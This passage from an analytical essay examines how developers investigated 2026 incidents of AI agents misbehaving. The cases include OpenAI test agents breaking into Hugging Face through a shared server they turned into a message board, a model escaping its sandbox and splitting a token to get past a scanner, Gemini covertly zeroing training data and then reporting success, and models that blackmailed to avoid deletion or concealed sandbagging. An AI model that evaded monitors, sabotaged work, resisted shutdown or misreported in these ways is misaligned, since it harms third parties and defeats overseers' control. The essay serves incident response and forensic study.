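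Investigators cannot count on recreating the environment afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that replayed agents may not repeat their earlier misconduct, partly because of randomness and partly because staff cannot reconstruct the environment perfectly. If a replayed agent leaves the monitoring script alone, the reason could be a file missing from the reconstruction. A snapshot of the environment taken before the repairs removes much of that doubt.

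Preserving evidence in July helped OpenAI link its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. On July 5 it took the compromised server offline but kept the server's storage. On July 20 responders preserved the files that the agents had stored in an outside account before removing them. The files included Hugging Face credentials, which gave responders their first firm link to the break-in. If they had deleted the files without preserving them, they might have taken longer to find out whom the agents had attacked.

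The copies need protection too, since they may contain working passwords, malicious code and instructions for another attack. The signing key that agents recovered on July 19 was left over from an earlier intrusion. OpenAI moved the saved versions of the responsible models into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their old locations, so staff can still study the models but few people can run them.

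Investigators also need a record of human decisions. Sidhu and colleagues count approvals, documented safeguards and how staff escalate problems as context worth preserving. A short note written at the time, stating what the responder knew and why the run continued, helps a later reviewer tell a poor decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

### How OpenAI's warning signs accumulated

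In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI concluded that they were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and an internal prototype that it never intended to release did most of the damage. The case is therefore much better evidence of how a developer responds than of what customers' agents do.

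The agents had no direct internet connection and obtained software packages from an internal server running Artifactory. They also used the server in two unintended ways, leaving messages on it for one another and exploiting it to fetch outside web pages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first stray file on the server to April 20 and the first message to May 12. An agent in a training run could not find a file that its task required, so it left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents discovered such notes the next day and added their own.

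| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who knew of it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents used the server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the server for both purposes in June |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff, who linked the scan to ExploitGym and the message board | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
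| July 5 | The server had failed under heavy agent activity | Incident responders, who found that agents had taken administrator control | OpenAI took the server offline, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity linked to the server | Incident responders | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day |

Staff at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and again on June 27. Yet when responders repaired the server on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the message board existed or appreciate why it mattered. They treated the event as a server security flaw, which it was, and fixed it. Others at the company knew that agents on separate tasks were sharing techniques.

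Part of the problem is getting human reports to the right people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A team that notices something odd in a training run needs somewhere to report it, even if the oddity doesn't look like a conventional security breach.

OpenAI already used monitors that read agents' chain of thought, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work rather than research workloads such as training and testing. The alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from cybersecurity tools, which can detect network scans and odd account activity but not a written plan to use another company's credentials.

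After the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again within minutes of midnight UTC on July 8. They built a new message board out of folder names and escaped the test environment through another previously unknown flaw. On July 10, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

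Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without identifying the attacker. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer trying to find out whether its own data was safe. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

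On July 20 the two companies compared evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the preserved files. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. The companies could match these records without knowing what the agents had intended.

### What OpenAI could have known at the time

Knowing the outcome makes earlier signs look more important. The April 20 file was one stray file on a busy server, and OpenAI identified it as the first only after searching backwards from the attack. It would be unfair to blame anyone for failing to predict the break-in from that file or the first note in May.

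The response on June 27 is harder to excuse. By then responders had established that agents in a hacking test were scanning the research network and using a shared server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The agents had left the intended test area, and a pause would only have delayed the evaluation. That was enough reason to pause them, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. In defence of the on-call staff, agents taking a hacking test are supposed to scan networks, so the alert may have looked like normal work in the wrong place. But the risk to other systems was the same whatever the agents' motive.

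The July 7 restart was more defensible, because OpenAI had by then blocked the paths it knew about, removed a shared credential and restricted the requests agents could make to the server. Responders could not have known which flaw the agents would exploit next, but they knew the agents had just found a previously unknown flaw in this server, and they should have considered it more likely that the agents would find another. They could have restarted a few runs under close observation, or kept the server disconnected until somebody had read the agents' messages.

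OpenAI missed another chance on July 17. Agents had posted live Hugging Face credentials on the message board six days earlier, so searching the server for "Hugging Face" would probably have revealed the connection. OpenAI had no particular reason to suspect its own agents then, and the lesson is only that checking one's own agents takes little effort when another company reports an attack by an AI.

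OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and a known attack is easier to detect than a new one.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert within 30 minutes unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false. This reverses the default that staff applied on June 27. If OpenAI had applied the same limit to the July 19 security alert, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33 UTC, before the agents read the stored secrets.

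Whether OpenAI was careless is now also a legal question, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16, 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds the allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested its models without adequate safeguards. These claims remain unproven. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Neither "ignored" nor "missed" exactly describes what happened on June 27, when staff saw the sign, investigated it and decided that the test could continue.

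### Pauses on less evidence

Anthropic stopped its security tests on weaker evidence, before it knew whether Claude had attacked anyone or why. On July 23, the first day of its review of old tests, it found transcripts in which Claude "may have" reached the internet, and it halted all such tests that day. It identified the three break-ins the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on July 27.

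The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days before, so Anthropic knew what to look for and how bad it could be. Anthropic also acted quickly only once it had a suspicion, and similar tests had continued for about three months after the April break-in.

OpenAI had paused a model before the Hugging Face attack. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and a limited number of OpenAI staff had access to it. In one case, it was supposed to post its results only to Slack, but a public benchmark's rules called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (its restricted environment) and posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them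 while its code was running.

The conflicting instructions may partly explain the GitHub post, but the model wrote openly that it was splitting the token to get round the scanner. OpenAI paused internal access without needing the same explanation for both incidents. It used the failures to build new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. A false alarm does little harm because a user who decides that the monitor was wrong can let the work continue.

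Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, and it failed only because it timed out. By July 20, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI had built the safeguards around these same failures and relied on its own monitoring to detect new ones.

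Pausing an agent, even promptly, can't take back information it has already shared. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That disclosure was harmless, but if the agent had published a password, OpenAI would have needed to get the post removed and the password changed.

### Telling the people affected

The organisation that an agent has attacked can often do more to limit the damage than the developer. It can change its passwords, check its logs and warn its customers, but only if it knows about the attack. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its Artifactory server software on July 6, a day after discovering the takeover. It told Hugging Face on July 20 that the two incidents were probably connected, within hours of finding the evidence.

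An early notice should state which systems the agent reached and when, what it may have taken, and how to block it. The notice can leave the cause open. OpenAI described its findings as preliminary in its public notice of July 21, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Anthropic likewise promised to update its July 30 post if details changed. It later withdrew the post's account of what Claude had believed, but the affected organisations didn't need that account to protect themselves.

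Loaded words can imply a motive that no one has shown. Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to calling the OpenAI agents "rogue". She argued that the term leads people to confuse autonomy with a faulty reward on an assigned task. A developer can instead write "The agent used your credentials without permission", which is accurate whether the cause was autonomy or a faulty reward.

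In June 2026, an agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Its developer learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, at least 72 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. Better monitoring could have shortened the time before the developer found out. Uncertainty about why an agent entered a portal doesn't justify delaying notice after that, so a developer could send a provisional notice on the day it confirms the access and send corrections later.

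### When the law requires a report

Laws mostly require AI incidents to be reported because of harm, but one trigger in California is deception. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

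The law covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, where this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
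- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, where this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it

These triggers do not mention intent, but a developer can hardly decide whether a model used deception to subvert monitoring without some view of what the model was doing and why. If the agent deleted the monitoring script because of a truncated search result, it did not use a deceptive technique. If it disguised the deletion to escape monitoring, it may have, although a single script in an ordinary project would probably not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore need more than 15 days to determine whether the legal duty applies.

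SB 53 reduces this problem by letting developers amend a report when they learn more and by exempting the reports from California's public records law. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with credible evidence of deception can therefore report possible deception and correct the report later. The law doesn't specify how sure a developer must be before it has "discovered" such an incident.

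Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died, and no public account put the damage near $1 billion. The deception trigger is more debatable. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tampered with their outputs to fool automated graders, but found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, it is far from clear whether the attack would trigger a report under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or a similar law in Illinois.

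According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it has the same deception trigger. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the deadline is 72 hours and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer is even less likely to have established a motive in three days than in California's fifteen, so a provisional report is more important in New York.

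European rules base reporting deadlines on the outcome of an incident and don't require a finding that the model deceived anyone. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to property. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models has its own schedule, which adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, the category closest to what happened at Hugging Face.

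Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and expose its confidential information. A developer could check for such conduct using network records and the third party's logs, before anyone had worked out what the agent knew.

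## What does it mean to say that an agent acted intentionally?

After a developer has stopped the harm and told the people affected, someone will ask whether the agent did it on purpose. The question could be about any of at least three claims, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

Suppose a manager asks an office agent to find a meeting room for Friday at ten. Every room is booked, so the agent cancels a colleague's booking and takes the room. Its conduct was directed at an outcome, since it looked for what stood in its way and removed it, and would have left the booking alone if another room had been free. But if the agent had never seen the office rule that only the person who made a booking may cancel it, the agent did not represent the cancellation as forbidden.

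Now suppose the agent had read the rule and written, "I can't cancel other people's bookings, but the manager needs this room," before cancelling. It represented its conduct as forbidden, but it may still have no lasting disposition to act that way. If staff rerun the request 100 times and the agent cancels a booking in two of them, it broke a rule on this occasion, but "an agent that overrides rules" would describe it poorly.

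A lasting disposition doesn't require knowledge of a rule either. An agent that has never seen the booking rule might cancel colleagues' bookings every week, in every office that uses the agent. It wouldn't be knowingly breaking the rule, but it would cause far more trouble than the agent that broke the rule twice in 100 runs.

*Model Incrimination* reaches a mixed conclusion of this kind about Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It finds that Kimi took shortcuts because of a real tendency to prefer less effort, but no good evidence that Kimi believed it was going against the user's wishes.

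### A motive as a pattern in behaviour

Researchers in model forensics, who investigate why a model took a concerning action, need some idea of what a motive is before they can look for one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines motives as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. The essay compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People take this stance when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. Saying so is useful if it predicts the program's moves, and it doesn't require a theory of what the program experiences.

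This definition makes motives testable. If an agent prefers less effort, it should take more shortcuts when the honest route gets longer. The drawback is that developers can't identify a motive from a single run. On this view, claiming that the agent deleted the monitoring script because it wanted to escape monitoring means predicting that it would interfere with monitoring in other projects too. If it never does, the claim explains very little, even if the agent once wrote that it would rather work unobserved.

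An agent's motives may not be simple. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson had a newer model, Kimi K2.5, improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client was using its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and Kimi disclosed concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files reduced that to 35%, and the rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers also removed several other considerations. Kimi also raised its concerns far more often with the company's board (88%) than with a regulator (23%), which is odd if its motive was purely ethical. A combination of factors can still predict behaviour well, but an incident report that gives one reason for an agent's action may leave out several others.

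### Can a model be divided against itself?

The essay on warning shots describes a more basic objection from Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of language models at Anthropic. A model may not have coherent motives. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it could hold a belief at one token but not at another. One circuit (a group of internal components that work together) could drive an action while another represents that action as wrong. The essay calls such a model "split-brained". "The agent knew it was forbidden" would then be true of one part of the model and might have nothing to do with the part that acted.

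Developers train a language model to play a helpful assistant, the character that users talk to. Lindsey's other worry is that the underlying model may also be influenced by things this character is unaware of. If Claude blackmails somebody in a test, it isn't clear that Claude is unethical in general.

The forensics researchers hope to avoid this objection by defining motives through behaviour, so that it doesn't matter whether a single process produces the pattern. They don't claim to have refuted the objection. Their approach works well for prediction. A company deciding whether to let an agent near another monitoring script mainly needs to know how often such agents interfere with one, and in what circumstances. The approach is less useful for finding out whether the agent recognised a prohibition, because a circuit that classifies an action as wrong without influencing it can't be detected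 from behaviour.

Some actions are hard to explain unless the agent's representation of an obstacle influenced them. The OpenAI model that cut a login token in two and disguised the pieces had no reason to do so except to get past the scanner. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a similar case from a simulation, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a planned training run at a fictional AI project. It reasoned that cancelling the run would alert the team, so it secretly replaced the data the run depended on with zeros. It then reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked pointed questions. Investigators should look for steps like these, which make sense only as ways to get around a rule or a person. Deleting a slow script would speed up a build whether or not the script was monitoring anyone,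 so the deletion alone is weak evidence that the agent meant to avoid monitoring.

### The case against reading minds into models

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers attribute intentions to AI much too readily. They accept that future models might scheme, but they criticize the evidence, comparing it to the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

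A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which thrilled researchers. Herbert Terrace, who had shared their hopes, then recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was a 16-sign string of repeated demands for an orange. A simpler explanation than language was that Nim had learned to keep signing until somebody gave him what he wanted.

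Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on AI scheming. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and seldom specifies what would count as scheming. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings tend to omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might simply have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that study's main claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

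They also object to the language, arguing that an agent deceives somebody only if it misleads them while having an accurate picture of the facts itself. If a faulty search tool led the agent to believe that nothing used the monitoring script, its report that the deletion was harmless was false but not deceptive. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The audience learns little from the performance about what the actor believes or would do off stage.

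People may be too quick to see intentions, but AI reviewers may have a different bias. According to *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models can match human verdicts about an event and still differ from people in the motives they spontaneously attribute. The researchers wrote their test material with help from language models and traced the mechanism in only one open model of 12 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much the bias affects monitors that read agents' logs. Still, a company that uses language models as monitors shouldn't assume the monitors err on the side of suspicion.

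### What each kind of evidence can support

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) share many of these concerns and propose a way to match claims to evidence in *Position*. They distinguish three levels, which the table applies to invented results for the deleted script.

| Level of evidence | What it establishes | Invented result for the deleted script | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How often a model does something under stated conditions | Agents delete the script in 12 of 100 reruns | Monitoring, further investigation, disclosure |
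| Functional | That the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic conditions, whatever the motive | Across many projects and wordings, deletions leave the safety team unable to see what agents do | Limits on deployment, regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | What causes the behaviour, after interventions and tests of other explanations | Agents delete the script when it reports on them, and leave equally slow scripts alone | Claims about intent, and safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

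Researchers don't have to work through the levels in order. They could identify the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour does much harm. But Gupta and colleagues would treat any claim about intent as unsupported unless there was causal-mechanistic evidence for it. By that standard, the transcript alone would not be enough evidence to say that the agent deleted the script to escape monitoring.

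They also want researchers to test rival explanations. A model that appears to resist its developer may have misread an ambiguous instruction or be playing a role. Training may have given it a habit of finishing tasks regardless of the consequences. It may also have a goal of its own, but investigators can't conclude that just because it's the most interesting possibility.

Even behavioural evidence can be less reliable than it appears. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical model answers using different AI graders and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also tested probes, which are tools for detecting signs of deception inside a model. The probes often wrongly flagged sarcasm and deceptive lines that models were reciting as an actor would.

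Newer research answers some of the criticism. Lynch and colleagues ran their training scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly, so the case above was not an isolated result. Ten of the other models never interfered covertly, although a model that did so 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of showing no covert interference in 20 runs. Critics could fairly reply that the scenario was an elaborate fiction. The simulation gave Gemini a history of objecting to the project, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues were also looking for failures, and they warn against ranking models by these rates.

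UK AISI has used a design closer to what its own critics asked for. It varied 12 features of the agent's situation independently to see which best explained unsanctioned behaviour. Six of these were "strategic" features, chosen to test long-standing theories of misalignment.

### How far the objections reach when the damage is real

Summerfield and colleagues were writing about research scenarios, before the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into real companies. Some of their objections are much weaker when applied to those incidents. For example, no control group is needed to establish that 15 real systems ran the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can justify precautions before intent is proven, but they object to describing uncertain evidence as settled.

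Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. Their position is compatible with quick containment. In the containment formula in the previous section, greater possible harm increases H and so justifies an earlier pause, but it doesn't increase p, the probability of further harm, or make the agent's guilt more likely.

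An actor who shoots somebody with a gun he believes is a prop is not a murderer, but the victim has still been shot, and investigators will ask what he noticed about the gun. Anthropic's models kept writing that they were in a simulation as evidence to the contrary accumulated. Role play may be part of the explanation for their conduct. If so, it would be a defence against the charge that they knowingly attacked real companies, but a much weaker defence against a charge of recklessness.

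Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that can do harm but always follows instructions is less dangerous, because people can tell it what to do. The 2026 incidents make this less reassuring. Anthropic's prompts never stated which systems were off limits, so clearer instructions might have helped. But a developer can't list every person and system that an agent must leave alone, and AISI's agent attacked outsiders in some runs even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

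The critics remain most persuasive on claims about a lasting disposition. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be cheating or an honest error, and only a pattern of calls would show which. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides models' errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is inconsistent from one attempt to the next. An agent that deletes monitoring scripts in run after run has a bias, while one that deletes a script today and corrupts an unrelated file tomorrow may be just as destructive without pursuing anything in particular.

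The amount of damage is a poor guide to whether an agent acted intentionally. If nobody had downloaded the package from PyPI, the model's conduct up to the upload would have been the same, as would the evidence about why it uploaded the package. Investigators should be wary of feeling surer about an agent's motive because the consequences were serious.

### Why the law can often do without intent

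Courts have long had to judge people, whose thoughts they can't read, and corporations, which have no single mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the methods courts use in these cases also suit AI. They hold that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. If liability always depended on intent, a company might avoid liability by having a program do something an employee would be liable for.

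The law has two ways around this problem. It can ascribe an intention to someone, as when it treats a person as having wanted an injury because they knew it was substantially certain. It can also apply an objective standard, which disregards what someone was thinking and compares what they did with what a reasonable person would have done.

Some laws do depend on a person's actual state of mind, and Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for this is to protect human freedom. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that protection, people would keep quiet for fear of being sued over an honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the protection to programs, which have no such freedom and can't be frightened into silence.

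In their scheme, the people and companies that design, train and use an agent must meet the standard of reasonable care. A chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person would be like a defective product, not a careless journalist. For the deleted script, a court taking this approach would ask whether the company should have let a coding agent delete a safety tool at all. Evidence about the agent's reasoning would matter mostly for showing what the company should have foreseen.

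In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would give such evidence a larger role. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted in goals and developed strategies, so their argument depends more on the kind of research that Summerfield and colleagues criticise.

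An objective standard can determine who pays for the damage, but not what an engineer should repair. The company might owe the same amount whether its agent misread a file or evaded monitoring. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead.

### Where recklessness fits

Lawyers commonly recognise several degrees of fault between pure accident and purpose. If the search tool does not show the script's users and no reasonable check would reveal them, the deletion is an accident. A person in the agent's place would be negligent if they skipped an obvious check and never considered the risk. The agent is reckless if it notices that the script may matter to the safety team and deletes it anyway to save time. It acts with knowledge if it is practically certain that the deletion will stop monitoring but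 cares only about the build, and with purpose if it deletes the script in order to stop monitoring.

These degrees concern awareness of harm, not awareness of a rule. An agent can take a serious risk that nobody thought to prohibit, or knowingly break a trivial rule without putting anyone at risk. This difference explains the disagreement over the word "misalignment", which Anthropic applies to recklessness and the forensics researchers reserve for knowing violations.

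Anthropic defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. A model can have this propensity without recognising any prohibition. The forensics definition instead concerns what the model knew during a single action, so it can apply even if the model never acts that way again.

Whether Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company counts as misaligned depends on the definition. The model had assumed, with hardly any checking, that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic calls the attack reckless and therefore misaligned. Under the forensics definition, the attack was not misaligned, because the model apparently didn't know it was acting against anyone's wishes.

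## How can competing explanations be tested?

Explanations that fit the same log often predict different behavior in slightly different circumstances, so an investigator can test them by changing the circumstances and observing what the agent does. If a truncated search result led the agent to delete the monitoring script, an agent that receives the full result should leave the script alone. If the agent wanted to escape monitoring, the full result should make little difference, but the agent should be less likely to delete a script that no longer reports to the safety team.

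*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that are mistaken about their situation from agents that prefer the wrong outcome. It adds that what an agent knows and prefers may not determine what it does. A better search tool would help only an agent that is mistaken about its situation.

### Reading first, then testing

*Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step method. Investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test what each one predicts, mainly by rerunning the agent in a changed situation.

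Reading an agent's runs comes first because people are bad at guessing how the agent understood its situation. Few people would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken defamatory material about Anthropic for a prompt injection. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even with a tool that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model, investigators would still have to know which questions to ask. It recommends reading many runs by hand.

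An agent that deleted a script might have written in its chain of thought that the build is slow, that nothing seems to use the script, and that the script sends every command to another team. Each remark suggests a different explanation for the deletion, but none proves why the agent did it. Investigators should write down what each explanation predicts before they run any tests, because afterwards they could make almost any result fit.

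The researchers practised on six simulated settings where agents did something concerning. In one, a coding agent got round a check it was supposed to satisfy. Another was a maths test with documents describing what would happen to the model's deployment if it scored too well. DeepSeek R1 often interpreted these documents as an instruction to underperform. The researchers also investigated reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They concluded that the most advanced models do this strategically and that weaker ones do not.

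To keep the results relevant to real incidents, the team recommends that such environments involve a motive that ordinary training produces, such as laziness, and that nothing in the prompt push the agent towards misconduct. The user's wishes should be clear, and the agent should be able to finish the task honestly, because cheating on an impossible task reveals little about what the agent would do when it had a choice.

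Nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, so the researchers' standard of proof is agreement among independent experiments, meaning experiments that would not all go wrong for the same reason. Agreement between an edit to the prompt and an experiment on the model's reasoning is stronger evidence than agreement among five rewordings of one prompt, because the rewordings are more likely to share a flaw.

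### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual edit changes only one feature of the situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises several cases in which other researchers used such edits.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the shutdown case from the first section. The models had orders to allow the shutdown and to finish their maths problems, and they stopped interfering once the instructions made clear which order took priority. A model trying to preserve itself would have had as much reason to resist as before, so the result favours confusion as the explanation. The result is not quite conclusive, because a firmer order might also deter a model that had understood the first one.

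Singh found something similar with Gemini 3 Pro. The instructions allowed Gemini to use only one specified tool. When that tool was corrupted, Gemini broke the rule, which could have been deliberate deception. It stopped breaking the rule when the instructions explained what to do if the tool didn't work.

Editing a prompt can also remove most of a behaviour but leave a troubling amount. Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who were threatening to delete them. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% without that instruction. A company that saw the lower rate would still have reason to investigate. Macar and colleagues examined the model's reasoning and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. Together,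 the two results make self-preservation a less convincing explanation, but they don't establish the right one.

Good edits are hard to make because the effect of one change can depend on what else is in the scenario. In the email experiment described earlier, Aditya and Gerson first replaced the surveillance material in the company's files with something mundane. Kimi K2.5 then disclosed concerns in none of its runs, down from 65%, which showed that it was reacting to the material rather than to a quirk of the setting. Next, they moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden, which on its own barely changed the rate (65% to 59%, which could be chance). After they removed several of Kimi's other reasons for concern, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

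An investigator who tested the country alone would have concluded that it was irrelevant. The deleted script poses the same problem. If the agent had two sufficient reasons to delete it, the slow build and the monitoring, removing either one wouldn't stop the deletions. So if the agent deletes the script just as often after staff remove the monitoring lines, that doesn't clear the agent. Staff should also test removing the monitoring after they have made the script fast.

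An edit meant to test one explanation can leave the original cue in place. If staff remove the lines that report to the safety team but leave the file named "safety_monitor", the agent may still believe that it is deleting a monitor. An edit can also change more than one thing at once. In one of the forensics team's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general. It often wrote the practice problems into the prompt, which raises the score on those problems without improving general ability. When it had to note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes this as a sign of poor judgement, not deliberate cheating. But a compulsory note can also make a model behave as if it is being watched, which might stop a deliberate cheat too. Testing a reminder that produces no record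 for anyone to read would help distinguish these explanations.

### Rerunning from the middle

In resampling, investigators rerun the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript without changing the situation. Anthropic did this with its research model, and the results are in the next section.

Suppose staff resample the run in which the agent deleted the script. When they restart from minute 30, before the agent searched for code that relied on the script, 4 of 100 reruns end in deletion. When they restart just after the search, 5 of 100 do, and from minute 36, when the agent has opened the script, 60 of 100 do. These results suggest that the truncated search result had a minor influence on the deletion and that something in the script's contents had a major one. They don't show whether the agent reacted to the lines that slow the build or to the lines that report on it, so staff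 would need to test an edited version of the script to find out.

To search a long transcript without resampling from every action, staff can resample from the halfway point, see whether the agent is already likely to misbehave, and then move to the middle of whichever half contains the change. A run of 1,000 actions takes about ten starting points. This method works well if the likelihood of misbehavior jumps at one point, but badly if it rises gradually over the whole run.

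Investigators can also resample single sentences of reasoning. Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a simple maths evaluation and a file of notes, supposedly from an earlier instance of the same model. In the notes, the earlier instance admitted making the questions artificially easy to prevent an accurate assessment of the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then had to say whether it had seen anything suspicious, and it answered "no" in 46.9% of runs.

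To test whether R1 had misunderstood the question, the researchers changed the notes to say that the earlier instance had tampered for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the notes were relevant. R1 might also have concealed the tampering because it objected to autonomous weapons, but when the notes came from a whistleblowing developer with the same objection, it did so in only 7.4% of runs, a sixfold drop. For other models, the rate fell by half at most.

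In its reasoning, R1 often wrote that it was the same model that had written the notes and should act consistently with it. To test whether these remarks influenced its behavior, the researchers discarded them as R1 wrote them and made it generate something else. Concealment of the tampering fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so the remarks had some influence, but most of the concealment remained. Changing the source of the notes had a far larger effect than removing the remarks, so R1's written reasoning seems to capture only part of how the source affected its behavior.

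Greater trust in its own notes is also unlikely to explain R1's behavior, because R1 questioned the notes' truth at similar rates in both versions (12.2% when the notes came from itself, 16.6% when they came from the developer).

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

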